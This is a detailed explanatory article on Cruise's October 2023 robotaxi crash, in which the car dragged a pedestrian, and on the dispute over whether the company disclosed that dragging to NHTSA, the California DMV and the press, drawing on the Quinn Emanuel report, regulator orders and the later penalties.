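# Cruise's October 3, 2023 regulator briefings and the dispute over the crash video

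## The crash, the video clips and what Cruise knew before the briefings

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car struck a pedestrian in downtown San Francisco, about three seconds after a human driver had hit her and thrown her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath it. Cruise, a San Francisco company about 79 percent owned by General Motors (GM), had charged for driverless rides since June 2022. The next day Cruise staff briefed federal, state and city officials, and a dispute followed over what those officials saw and heard. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) maintained that Cruise neither showed nor mentioned the car pulling forward. Most of the Cruise staff involved maintained that they had played a video of the whole event, over a poor internet connection.

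The DMV issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars in California, and it suspended Cruise's on October 24. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety nationwide, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses paid passenger service. Relations were already strained, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024): that August, a week after the CPUC had widened Cruise's permission, one of its cars collided with a fire truck, and the DMV asked the company to scale back.

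### The Quinn Emanuel report

Most of the public detail about the briefings comes from a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC in January 2024. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote it for Cruise and GM, which jointly hired the firm the day after the DMV's suspension order. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including emails, texts and Slack messages, and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors.

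Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators, so its report's account of what officials saw or said in meetings relies on Cruise's people and on what the agencies had put in writing. The firm also couldn't reach some Cruise people, because the company cut 24 percent of its workforce in December, during the inquiry. It judged the missing interviews inessential. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. When Cruise published the report, it waived legal privilege over its in-house lawyers' messages about the crash, but not over privileged communications with GM.

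Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that the material presents Cruise as favorably as possible. That assumption is sensible for the firm's judgments about intent, but it matters less for the time-stamped messages, many of which embarrass Cruise. The chronology of the night is based largely on those messages.

### The crash

Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause, and attached a heavily redacted copy of its analysis. At about 9:29 p.m., a Nissan Sentra and the Cruise car set off side by side from a green light at Market Street. A woman was crossing 5th Street on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking and carried her on its hood and roof for more than a second. She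 landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. The Cruise car began braking in the last quarter of a second before impact, struck her at about 18.6 mph, and ran over her with its left front wheel.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began moving again 0.05 seconds later. Exponent traced the second movement to the collision-detection software, which uses an object's track just before contact to determine where it hit the car. The woman was so low and so close that the car's lidar (laser ranging) sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out toward the next lane, and the software classed the collision as a side impact. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but its programming for a side impact called for a pullover maneuver to reach a "minimal risk condition" (MRC), a safe stop out of traffic. The car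 was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so it drove on to find a better place to stop.

The car traveled about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging the pedestrian. Her body resisted the motion, causing a mismatch between the car's wheel speeds. This triggered a fault response, and the car came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without that response, it could have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles over this software, and NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying that with the update the car "would have remained stationary".

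Cruise focused that night on a separate question, who was at fault for the first collision. The police found the Nissan's driver, who fled, "most at fault". Exponent thought that a reasonable human in the Cruise car's position would probably have hit the woman too. Koopman puts more weight on another of Exponent's calculations, that a car braking the moment she landed in its lane would have missed her.

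### Six recordings

By morning Cruise had six video versions of the event, and much of the parties' dispute is about which ones an official or a reporter saw.

| Recording | Ready | What it shows and where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 3-second recording | 9:29 p.m. | Four camera panes with sound; the moments around the Cruise car's impact |
| 14-second clip | 9:32 p.m. | Nine panes, no sound; the collisions, ending before the pullover |
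| 21-second media version | 10:04 p.m. | Four panes of the 14-second clip, slowed down; ends at about the Cruise car's impact |
| 4-second cut | 1:06 a.m. | One pane; only the Nissan hitting the woman, with the Cruise car out of view |
| 12-second cut | 3:21 a.m. | Nine panes; ends after she lands in front of the Cruise car, before it hits her |
| Full Video, 45 seconds | 2:14 a.m., posted to staff at 6:28 a.m. | Nine panes, no sound; the collisions, the pullover and the dragging |

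It is unclear where the shortest recording starts and ends. Koopman says it covers only the collision. The technology blogger Dan Luu, in his notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, says it covers the three seconds after the collision, which would include the start of the second movement.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, made the 4-second cut himself. Interviewees said he wanted to show the Nissan's role and spare viewers the sight of the woman's injuries. The vice president of global government affairs asked for the 12-second cut to show to policymakers. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone showed regulators the 4-second cut and concluded, on balance, that nobody showed them the 12-second cut. The dragging is clear only in the Full Video, where it appears in one of nine panes, filmed by a camera on the car's left side. Someone watching the forward views could miss it.

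The end point of the media version is less certain than the table suggests. The law firm put it just before the Cruise car's impact in one passage and at the point of impact in another, but news reports describe later footage. According to Audacy, CBS News watched footage in which the woman landed on the hood and fell in front of the car, which "rolled over her and stopped". NBC Bay Area's *San Francisco woman trapped under autonomous Cruise vehicle after being struck* also describes footage of the car running her over, and Michigan Public (2023) placed the end right after the impact. Perhaps the media version ran slightly longer than the lawyers wrote, or some reporters saw the 14-second clip. None of these accounts mentions the car moving a second time.

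### Who knew, and when

The first people in a position to know of the dragging were contractors at Cruise's remote assistance center in Arizona, who connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. A Cruise employee interviewed two of these operators the following week. According to the employee's notes, one had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could hear the bumps, and the other had seen the car "already pulling over to the side". Koopman infers that the center seemed to know of the dragging almost at once. The notes don't quite establish that, since they don't record either operator connecting the pullover with a person under the car. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two operators only after the December layoffs. One declined an interview and the other never replied.

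A contractor at the scene found blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car's final position and took more than 100 photographs and videos. He told the law firm he had some understanding of the dragging. Someone instructed him to bring his phone in instead of posting the images to the usual Slack channel; he believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The images reached an internal database at 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onward, but its logs cannot show who looked at the photographs.

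Cruise's incident team first graded the crash as minor, then raised it to the top severity level by 11:30 p.m. and paged up to 200 more people into a virtual "War Room", a video call with its own Slack channel. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any employee knew of the dragging that night. However, two interviewees remembered talk of it on the War Room call, and one of them said this happened before his shift ended at 4:00 a.m. The first written mention of the dragging, at 3:45 a.m., could have prompted that conversation.

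The Full Video, which could have settled the question earlier, was available at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system alerted staff only when all of the car's data had finished uploading, more than four hours later. So the director of systems integrity, an engineer who would play the video at that day's briefings, had to work out the car's movement from the remote assistance data. At 3:45 a.m. he told the War Room channel, which then had 77 employees, that the car had stopped beside the Nissan and then driven forward "another 1-2 car lengths". When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car as it moved, he replied, "I believe so."

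More than 100 people joined the crisis management meeting at 6:00, where he raised the point again. At 6:25 the chief operating officer, Gil West, relayed it to six other senior leaders, including Vogt. In his message, as Luu transcribes it, West wrote that the car had moved one or two lengths but did not mention that anyone was beneath it. Vogt replied by proposing to simulate what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he said "might be quite powerful". The link to the Full Video appeared in the War Room channel at 6:28. The senior leadership team met at 6:45, and one attendee recalled: "We knew the vehicle came to a stop, then accelerated again." At 6:56 another engineer posted a summary of the crisis meeting and warned that anyone who compared Cruise's footage with a video already on social media could work out how far the car had gone.

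Quinn Emanuel counted 109 people, plus employees in five conference rooms, at the two meetings, both of which took place before the first official briefing. The fact was therefore widely known at Cruise, but not everyone who later briefed regulators had necessarily taken it in. David Estrada, the senior vice president of government affairs, apparently attended neither meeting, although he was in the Slack channel where the engineers had written about it.

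### The "complete stop"

Early news stories blamed the Cruise car for the crash and left out the Nissan. A San Francisco Fire Department statement also omitted the Nissan, describing a woman "pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle". Cruise had the 14-second clip within minutes and knew that the stories were wrong. It gave a copy to police officers, who in exchange let Cruise take the car instead of impounding it. The War Room then focused mainly on correcting the press. Cruise later counted 165 pieces of coverage, its highest spike for any incident, and the vice president of global government affairs wrote to Estrada that "we are under siege".

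At 12:16 a.m. the communications team drafted background points for reporters, including that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The public statement followed at 12:53 and did not mention the pullover. According to the law firm, nobody involved knew of the dragging yet, and no message it quoted contradicts this.

After 6:45 that defense no longer held. The senior leaders discussed amending the statement but decided not to, according to one interviewee because they feared that editing it would lose them credibility. An employee summed up their position on the video as "not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". Communications staff kept showing reporters the media version and supplying the "complete stop" line into the afternoon, although senior members of the team now knew this was misleading. The car had stopped for only a twentieth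 of a second, which no reader would have understood from that line. *Woman gets pinned under driverless car after being hit by other vehicle* (Deliso, 2023), an ABC News story, attributed the claim to Cruise, while the CNBC story carried by NBC Bay Area stated it as fact.

On October 5 a Forbes reporter asked Cruise about a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. Cruise chose not to respond. The next day Forbes published what seems to have been the first public report of the dragging. Cruise's vice president of communications held that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Cruise kept the "complete stop" line in its talking points until October 13, when a lawyer objected to it.

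Smith calls this the "undeniably egregious part" of the affair and concludes that at some point Cruise began misleading the public intentionally. The messages support his conclusion. In a January 2024 statement, Cruise admitted that it had failed to update its press statement once it knew the facts. It repeated its lawyers' explanation that it had a "myopic focus" on the false story about who hit the woman first.

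### "The video speaks for itself"

Cruise's leaders meant to treat officials differently from reporters, though the planning began similarly. At 1:10 a.m. Estrada urged colleagues to show policymakers the woman landing in front of the car and then "Cut it there." Two of his staff objected and argued for the 14-second clip, the fullest version they had then. Judging by the messages, none of them knew about the dragging, so the exchange does not prove that they planned to hide it. They did know that the Cruise car had hit her, which Estrada's cut would have left out. He soon suggested playing the short clip first, to "establish clear fault of human driver", and then the wider scene.

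Once the Full Video arrived, the teams preparing the briefings decided to show it. A Cruise employee would outline the crash, the director of systems integrity would play the video, and they would wait for questions. Interviewees repeatedly told Quinn Emanuel that "the video speaks for itself". Staff preparing for the NHTSA briefing drafted an answer on why the car had moved again, in case someone asked. The firm accepted that the plan reflected a good-faith intention to disclose but called it "fundamentally flawed". It could work only if officials had a clear picture, noticed the movement in one silent pane and then asked about it. Several Cruise employees at the briefings had not watched the Full Video beforehand, and they told the firm that they learned of the dragging when it played for the officials.

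## The NHTSA videoconference and the written crash reports

At 7:25 a.m. on October 3, Cruise's head of regulatory engagement emailed NHTSA to offer a briefing on the crash. An official replied with a list of topics the agency wanted covered. The list, which appears in the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed, included the car's "control dynamics" before the incident "and following impact", and whether the driving software or a remote assistant could tell that a pedestrian was trapped under the car. NHTSA also asked for video. Cruise planned to wait for questions after the video that day, but NHTSA had sent the most important one in writing before the call began.

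### Preparing for the call

Six employees met at 9:05 a.m. to prepare. One employee's notes show that they discussed when to send NHTSA a video and "where we end the video". They considered the 14-second clip but chose the Full Video because, according to their Slack messages, they did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball".

The notes also record the deputy general counsel's view of the car's second movement: "Biggest issue candidly." She thought Cruise would have to explain that the car had moved and why. The director of systems integrity suggested answering that remote assistance had classed the crash as a minor collision, and that the car's design allowed it to pull over after one. Exponent later blamed the car's own software. If NHTSA pressed the point, the team would reply that its analysis was only preliminary.

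According to the talking points from the same meeting, the deputy general counsel was to tell NHTSA that "[w]e have not identified a fault in AV [autonomous vehicle] response". That line is hard to reconcile with her own view of the biggest issue. Still, the preparation counts in Cruise's favor on one point, since people who plan to conceal a fact don't usually draft an answer about it. The director was also to walk through the video, and a proper walkthrough would have covered the movement.

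### Half an hour on video

The videoconference ran from 10:30 to 11:00 a.m., with six people on each side. The director gave a general account of the crash and played the video two or three times from his home computer. His internet connection kept failing, and the picture froze or went black or white. At least two Cruise attendees also remembered that he paused the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. They thought he had got caught up in answering and had no ulterior motive. He did not narrate the video in any detail, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the pullover maneuver or the dragging. The Cruise attendees whom Quinn Emanuel interviewed agreed that NHTSA did not see the Full Video clearly or in its entirety.

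Cruise staff usually blamed the bad connection afterward, but the pause complicates that explanation. A bad connection could have frozen the picture by accident, but any of the presenter's five colleagues could have asked him to resume the paused video.

When a colleague asked Cruise's managing counsel how the NHTSA call had gone, he answered, "Actually as well as it could," and added that the video "cut out before the vehicle started moving again after initial brake". He wrote that Cruise would send the complete version and that he thought NHTSA would have questions about it. He was evidently writing before the upload that afternoon, weeks before the DMV accused Cruise of anything, which makes his message better evidence than any of the later recollections. It supports Cruise's claim that the video failed, but it also shows that a Cruise lawyer understood within hours that the briefing had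 not conveyed the most important fact. The team's talking points, which someone edited after the call, have the label "[Not discussed]" beside the question about the car's movement.

The officials could not have known what they had missed. The meeting notes record their reaction as "Video worth 1000 words," and two of them ended the call by thanking Cruise for getting in touch so quickly.

### "The last thing you would want to do"

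According to the meeting notes, a NHTSA official asked whether remote assistance could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and then whether the sensors could. The director said yes to both. The second answer is hard to reconcile with Exponent's later finding that the car's lidar had picked up little more than one raised leg. The director may have been thinking of the cameras, one of which filmed the dragging.

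Around this point someone remarked that, while the woman was still under the car, moving it was "the last thing you would want to do". Cruise's attendees disagree about who said it. At least two remembered the director saying it and a NHTSA official repeating it, while a third thought the official said it first and the director agreed. One attendee, citing notes as well as memory, quoted the director as saying, "As pedestrian is under vehicle last thing want to do is maneuver". The managing counsel, who admitted his memory was "vague", thought the director had only passed on the first responders' instruction not to move the car, and that the official had added the remark. The version based on notes deserves the most weight, though even that comes from a message written three weeks after the call.

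The director may have meant the remark innocently. First responders had repeatedly told remote assistance to disable the car and keep it parked while they freed the woman, and the conversation had turned to that subject. But an official who had watched a video that stopped at the impact could easily have taken the same words as an assurance that the car had not moved afterward. Quinn Emanuel accepted that the innocent reading was logical but still thought Cruise should have clarified the point. The director and the deputy general counsel were both on the call, and both knew that the car had moved after the impact.

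The messages Quinn Emanuel quotes about this remark date from the night of October 23, after Cruise staff had learned that the DMV was about to suspend the company's permit. The deputy general counsel wrote that Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, needed to know about it. In a separate exchange, an attendee who heard the same worry from a colleague replied that they should share it "if it's relevant", but that it was "not the main point here".

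### The upload and the 1-day report

NHTSA's link for uploading the video arrived at 10:59 a.m., as the call was ending, and Cruise sent the Full Video at 1:40 p.m. This is the strongest evidence that Cruise did not set out to hide the dragging from NHTSA. Cruise's senior director of federal affairs relied on it when he said he "stands by" the company's conduct, arguing that the officials could have asked questions during the call or after they received the video. He overlooks that NHTSA had asked about the car's motion after impact in an email that morning and had not received a full answer.

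Cruise also had to report the crash to NHTSA in writing. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024) explains that the Standing General Order requires a company to report a qualifying crash within one calendar day of learning of it and to file an update on the tenth day. If material new information comes in later, the company must update the report by the fifteenth of the following month. On the form, the company gives a narrative of the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

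Cruise assigned the 1-day report to a paralegal. At 11:30 a.m., half an hour after the videoconference, he sent a draft to the managing counsel, the deputy general counsel and a communications director. Company policy required the last two to approve it. The reviewers changed the account of how the woman came to be in front of the Cruise car. The revised text described her as passing "completely" through the car's lane before the Nissan hit her, and the Nissan as "deflecting" her into the car's path instead of "launching" her. Cruise also deleted a line saying the crash had not damaged its car. Nobody discussed adding the pullover maneuver or the dragging, and the paralegal filed the report without them at 2:37 p.m.

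He told Quinn Emanuel that he did not know about the dragging at the time, but both lawyers knew. One had called the movement the biggest issue that morning, and the other had been on the call when the video cut out.

Some Cruise interviewees defended the omission by arguing that the narrative only had to describe the collision, not what the car did afterward. In late October, the managing counsel made a similar argument in a draft answer for a staff meeting, writing that the reports existed to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred and that Cruise had followed its "usual practice". The argument is weak because the form explicitly asks for post-crash details. The employee who had set up Cruise's NHTSA reporting system, and who was on vacation that week, thought the report should have included the dragging, and Quinn Emanuel agreed.

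The appeal to usual practice may have been sincere, though. When Cruise later reviewed its past NHTSA filings, it found four more reports that needed further detail about the role or performance of its driving system, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries. If Cruise habitually left such details out of minor reports, it might have done the same in a major one. That would make deliberate concealment less likely, but it would also mean that the reporting problem extended beyond this crash.

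More seriously, the draft answer stated that Cruise had shown NHTSA the full video at the morning meeting, although its writer had told a colleague on October 3 that the video cut out before the car moved again. The deputy general counsel replied "LGTM" (looks good to me). Bleich did not use the answer at the October 30 meeting but instead asked staff to be patient while Quinn Emanuel investigated.

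### "No updates"

The paralegal alone was responsible for the 10-day report. Cruise's procedure let him decide whether anything had changed, and he needed approval only to add something. A report that repeated the old narrative could therefore go out without any lawyer reading it.

The paralegal asked three colleagues on Slack whether there were any updates on the incident, particularly on the pedestrian's condition. An employee who dealt with the police replied, "Unfortunately no." That employee later said he had been answering only the question about her condition, but the paralegal took the reply to mean there were no updates at all. He also checked the incident database, which held the photographs from the scene, and found no updates. Although Forbes had already reported the dragging, the report he filed stated, "There are no updates related to this incident", and repeated the original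 narrative.

Quinn Emanuel dates this filing to October 10, and NHTSA dates it to October 11. The time difference might explain this, since a report submitted late in the evening in California would have reached Washington the next day. Either way, Cruise filed it just before learning that NHTSA was unhappy.

### NHTSA's complaint

On October 12, a NHTSA official phoned Cruise to say that the agency planned to open a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a safety defect investigation. It would cover the October 2 crash and three other incidents involving pedestrians. Five government affairs employees met the official remotely the next day. Bleich and Estrada, the government affairs chief, knew about the meeting but did not attend.

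Cruise's talking points for the meeting called such evaluations "punitive" and questioned NHTSA's motives, given that officials had raised no remaining concerns at the October 3 briefing. Some attendees recalled that the official said little in reply, except that Cruise had not disclosed on October 3 that the car moved after the impact and dragged the woman. NHTSA had learned this only from the video Cruise sent afterward. A Cruise employee's notes from the meeting record the official's concern "that you didn't stay stopped" and a speed of about 7.5 mph.

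This is the closest the Quinn Emanuel report comes to NHTSA's own account of the briefing, though it is secondhand, drawn from Cruise's notes and interviews. It matches the managing counsel's message on the main point. A colleague who later summarized the same meeting for Bleich gave a weaker version of the complaint, reporting that the official had "mentioned the post-collision movement" and declined another briefing.

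NHTSA opened the evaluation on October 16, citing two crash reports from Cruise and two other incidents it had found in videos on public websites.

### The third report

GM pushed Cruise to correct the record. Bleich had not reviewed either of the first two reports. After speaking with GM, he asked for a copy of the 1-day report and asked whether Cruise had told NHTSA about the second movement in any later report or oral briefing. He then urged staff to update the report early, writing on November 1 that what mattered now was to be "complete and accurate in our reporting of this event to our regulators".

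The managing counsel still did not think the update needed to mention the dragging, since Cruise was about to describe it in its recall report. Cruise added it only after further urging from GM and direction from Bleich. The new sentence described the car as trying to leave traffic, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary". Cruise filed the update, which Quinn Emanuel calls the 30-day report, on November 3, and NHTSA gives the same date. Cruise had filed the recall report, which used almost identical words, the day before. NHTSA had video of the dragging within a day of the crash, but Cruise did not include the dragging in a formal report until a month later.

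### The penalties

NHTSA and Cruise settled over the crash reports on September 26, 2024, with a consent order and a $1.5 million civil penalty. NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the first two reports but omitted it; the order includes no admission from Cruise. In its account of October 3, NHTSA acknowledged receiving the video before the 1-day report but did not discuss the videoconference. Cruise also had to submit a plan to improve its reporting, with an emphasis on presenting facts objectively, and to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks.

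Seven weeks later, on November 14, Cruise entered a deferred prosecution agreement in the criminal case. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but hold off pursuing it while the company meets conditions. The announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, describes the charge as providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility for the charge and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, run a safety compliance program and report to prosecutors every year for three years.

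The prosecutors' account of the videoconference largely matches Cruise's. They wrote that employees had tried to show a video that included the dragging, but that this portion did not play "due to technical difficulties". They did not mention the pause. Their acceptance of the technical problems carries some weight, because the FBI and the Department of Transportation's inspector general had investigated the case and Cruise had made witnesses and some privileged documents available. The false record in the case was the written report. The videoconference came before that report, although Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reverses the order. The true order is worse for Cruise, because its managing counsel already knew when he received the draft that the video had failed to show NHTSA the dragging.

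The agreement is harder to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion on intent. In January 2024, the firm found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise employees intentionally sought to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted a charge that includes intent as an element. The charge covers attempts to influence an investigation as well as attempts to impede one, and no court tested the evidence because Cruise settled. The announcement does not identify who had that intent, and the paralegal who wrote the narrative denied knowing about the dragging.

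Cruise could have intended NHTSA to have the video and still wanted the written account to be about the Nissan. Falsifying a report about something visible in a video it had sent an hour earlier seems odd, but the report was the formal record, and an official who trusted its narrative would have had little reason to study one silent pane out of nine.

NHTSA closed its defect investigation on January 14, 2025, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). ABC News' *NHTSA closes preliminary investigation into General Motors' Cruise robotaxis* reported that the agency took no further action. General Motors had announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, and it bought out Cruise's remaining outside shareholders in February 2025. The consent order's two-year base term ran to September 26, 2026, and NHTSA had the option to extend it by up to a year. The deferred prosecution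 agreement's original term runs until November 2027. In September 2026, Cruise was asking a federal judge in Michigan to reject investors' bid for class certification in a suit over its claims about the robotaxis' capabilities, according to Law360's *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit*.

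## The DMV and Highway Patrol meeting and the conflicting accounts of it

The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, already had an appointment at Cruise's offices on October 3 to discuss expanding the company's San Francisco fleet. At 4:25 a.m. he emailed to ask whether Cruise wanted to reschedule "given current events". Estrada kept the appointment and added a briefing on the crash. Half an hour after the NHTSA call ended, Cruise briefed the DMV, which had the power to take its cars off California's roads. The same engineer presented at both briefings.

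### The email and the agenda

At 8:17 a.m. Estrada sent Bleich and the vice president of global government affairs a message that Quinn Emanuel interpreted as a plan to show the DMV the 4-second cut of the Nissan hitting the woman and then the Full Video. Bleich agreed. Eleven minutes later Estrada emailed Gordon a summary of the crash, which he promised to "review in detail" at the meeting. The summary left out the pullover maneuver and the dragging. Vice's *Cruise Exec Omitted Pedestrian Dragging in Summary of Self-Driving Car Incident* reported that the summary only vaguely mentioned the car "making impact" with the pedestrian, and argued that the omission supported the DMV's side of the dispute.

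The email is weak evidence about which video Cruise played. Estrada had apparently missed both early meetings where staff discussed the dragging, and his message minutes earlier suggests that he wanted the officials to see the whole recording. But the email meant that Gordon arrived with a senior executive's written account that omitted the second movement.

Six employees prepared for the meeting from 11:05 to 11:25. Neither Bleich nor Estrada, who were both about to meet with Gordon, joined them. The team chose to play only the Full Video. Its talking points did not mention the second movement, although the director of systems integrity and the deputy general counsel had discussed it before the NHTSA call. The agenda linked to the 12-second cut, not the Full Video. It is the only document from that morning that points to a shorter clip, though the link may have been left over from the overnight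 planning. The agenda for the city agencies' briefing that afternoon linked to the Full Video.

### Who saw what

The meeting began at 11:30 a.m. Bleich, Estrada and Gordon sat together at Cruise's offices, while six other Cruise employees and eight officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol (CHP) joined remotely. The director of systems integrity shared his screen for more than 20 minutes. According to a government affairs manager's notes, the director showed the video "a couple times", and a DMV deputy director asked to see it again to understand "the behavior of the pedestrian". Nobody from Cruise told the officials about the dragging, and Cruise does not claim otherwise.

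Three Cruise interviewees remembered a brief mention of the car reaching a minimal risk condition, which would be the closest anyone came to disclosing the pullover. The manager's notes do not include it. Quinn Emanuel thought the term would tell anyone who knew it that the car had tried to pull over, though not that a person was underneath. But the term does not necessarily imply a pullover. The DMV's definition, which the firm quotes, covers any "low-risk operating condition" that a car resorts to when something fails. An official who thought the car had braked and stayed put could have taken the phrase to mean that.

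The accounts of the video differ more sharply:

| Account | What the officials saw |
|---|---|
| DMV, in its October 24 orders | Footage that ended with the car's first stop |
| Most Cruise attendees | The Full Video, played more than once, with connection trouble |
| One Cruise attendee | Not the Full Video; he shared the DMV's recollection |
| Bleich | He watched the officials, not the screen, and could not recall whether the video showed the dragging |

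Several Cruise attendees believed the officials had seen the whole video at least once. Some added that officials were too shocked to keep watching and had their heads in their hands.

Cruise's attendees were not all sure which video the DMV saw. Quinn Emanuel wrote that all but one of them said it was the Full Video, but added two pages later that others could not remember which video it was or whether the dragging was visible. The attendee who disagreed was also uncertain, later writing to colleagues that he remembered the DMV's version, but that this "probably speaks to the fact that it was the next day and quick".

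Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, sat through the presentation in the same room as Gordon. He said he left the meeting still unaware of the dragging, the presentation's most important fact, and learned of it around noon.

### Three explanations

Perhaps the Full Video played to the end and the officials missed the last part. The dragging appeared in only one of nine silent panes, and the request for a replay suggests that the DMV was concentrating on how the woman came to be in the road. During another DMV meeting on October 16, two Cruise employees messaged each other about what had happened on October 3. One wrote, "I remember we did. But they did not notice." When the other mentioned the technical difficulties, the first replied that they had not affected the last part. However, city officials who watched the Full Video over a good connection on the afternoon of October 3 noticed the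 movement and asked about it. Nine state officials would all have had to miss it, even though they watched the recording more than once.

A failing connection would explain that better. At noon, right after the meeting, the director messaged the vice president of global government affairs, "sorry for the bandwidth issues." She replied, "it's okay." Neither had any reason yet to invent an excuse, so this exchange is the best single record of the meeting. The manager recorded no connection trouble, but the manager's notes are brief, so the omission is weak evidence against a written apology. The apology doesn't show when the picture failed. For the officials to have missed the dragging this way, the video must have frozen or gone blank near the end each time it got that far, or the presenter must have stopped it there, as at least two colleagues remembered him doing on the NHTSA call.

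The remaining possibility is that he played a shorter clip. The 12-second cut linked in the agenda and the 4-second cut don't fit the DMV's description, because neither shows the Cruise car hitting the woman. The 14-second clip fits well, since it ends after the collisions but before the pullover. Quinn Emanuel discounted the two shorter cuts but did not separately address the 14-second clip. However, no attendee is on record as remembering that clip, and the team had just decided to use only the Full Video.

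Cruise's security analysts examined the director's computer to determine which video he had shown. They confirmed that he had the Full Video and other versions at the time of the meeting and that he had shared his screen, but they could not verify which version he played or whether it ran to the end. The director then checked his media player and reported that the Full Video was "the only file viewed in the history". However, he could not remember whether he had used that player or a web browser for the DMV. He had presented at four briefings that day, so the history could reflect any of them.

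Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise probably played or tried to play the Full Video, and that there was a "significant likelihood" that transmission problems kept the officials from seeing the dragging. That seems right, because it is consistent with most people on both sides honestly reporting what they remember, and it does not assume that anyone switched files. But it is still possible that Cruise played the 14-second clip instead.

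### October 10 to 16

On October 10, after Forbes had reported the dragging, the DMV wrote to Cruise asking for a full video by midnight. It wanted nine camera views, from 60 seconds before the car touched the pedestrian until the police told remote assistance to disable the car's driving system. The DMV maintained that it had learned of the car's second movement from another agency, which Transport Topics' *California Stops Cruise From Operating Without Drivers* identified as NHTSA.

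Cruise staff debated what to send, citing legal concerns, and sent nothing that night. The request came up briefly the next day at a meeting on another subject, and Cruise "did not commit to anything", according to an employee's message. The DMV provided an upload link, and Cruise replied that it would like to present the video before uploading it.

On October 13, after a three-day delay, Cruise presented a nine-minute recording in two parts, with six panes instead of nine. The recording included the pullover, but not the low front camera views that showed the impact and the movement most clearly. Only one side view showed the woman's legs under the car. Cruise had some excuse, because the 45-second Full Video was too short to cover the period the DMV had asked for, and staff had discussed technical problems with making a longer version.

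The officials were suspicious. One felt that "we skipped over some portion of it", and another asked Cruise to confirm that the car had stayed stopped until remote assistance connected. Interviewees remembered an official objecting, "this is not the video we saw, where is the 9 camera view?" The 14-second clip also has nine panes, so this objection doesn't show that the DMV had seen the Full Video on October 3. The vice president of global government affairs told colleagues that the DMV wanted only "the original video we showed them last week". Cruise uploaded the Full Video at 12:19 p.m., ten days after NHTSA received it.

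Three days later, at another routine meeting, the officials accused Cruise of withholding that video on October 3. One DMV representative said Cruise had "misled" them. A CHP official argued that the company had an "affirmative duty" to tell them things they did not ask about. The officials also asked why the car had moved with a woman underneath it, and Cruise's director of systems integrity explained the pullover verbally.

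Two Cruise employees phoned their contacts that evening to repair relations. The government affairs manager reported that a DMV official believed him about the video but said Cruise had not gone over the ending in detail, "and therefore they missed the portion" where the car moved again. The vice president reported that a CHP official said his side felt "punked" but conceded that they should pay more attention. The vice president's message ended, "We rehabilitated the dynamic I believe." These accounts are the closest thing to official support for Cruise's version, but they come secondhand from employees who wanted to report a success, and an official smoothing over a quarrel might concede more than he believed.

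They had not. On October 23, a political consultant told her that, according to the governor's office, the DMV was "pissed" and planned to suspend the permit. Estrada called Gordon. By Estrada's account, Gordon maintained that Cruise either had not shown the video or should have pointed out the dragging. The next morning Vogt joined a second call, which he described as a "Hail Mary". Gordon told him that the DMV and CHP attendees did not remember seeing the Full Video. Vogt insisted that Cruise had shown it but did not press the point because he was trying to save the permit.

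### The suspension orders and Cruise's reply

The DMV suspended two permits on October 24, in separate orders that gave the same account of the facts but different legal grounds. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) suspended the deployment permit, which allowed commercial service, on the grounds that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had "misrepresented any information related to safety of the autonomous technology". In the order for the driverless testing permit, the California DMV (2023) cited the need for immediate suspension to protect people on the road and an "act or omission" that made Cruise's testing an unreasonable risk, but did not allege misrepresentation. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) listed all four grounds and allowed Cruise to test with a safety driver.

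When Quinn Emanuel described the basis for the suspension, it quoted only the two testing-permit grounds and left out the more damaging accusation. The DMV supported that accusation by writing that Cruise "failed to disclose" the pullover maneuver at the meeting. It did not allege a specific false statement or make a finding about intent, so the accusation is narrower than it sounds. The accusation also did not depend on which video Cruise had played, because even proof that the Full Video had run to the end would not have answered the complaint that nobody explained the maneuver.

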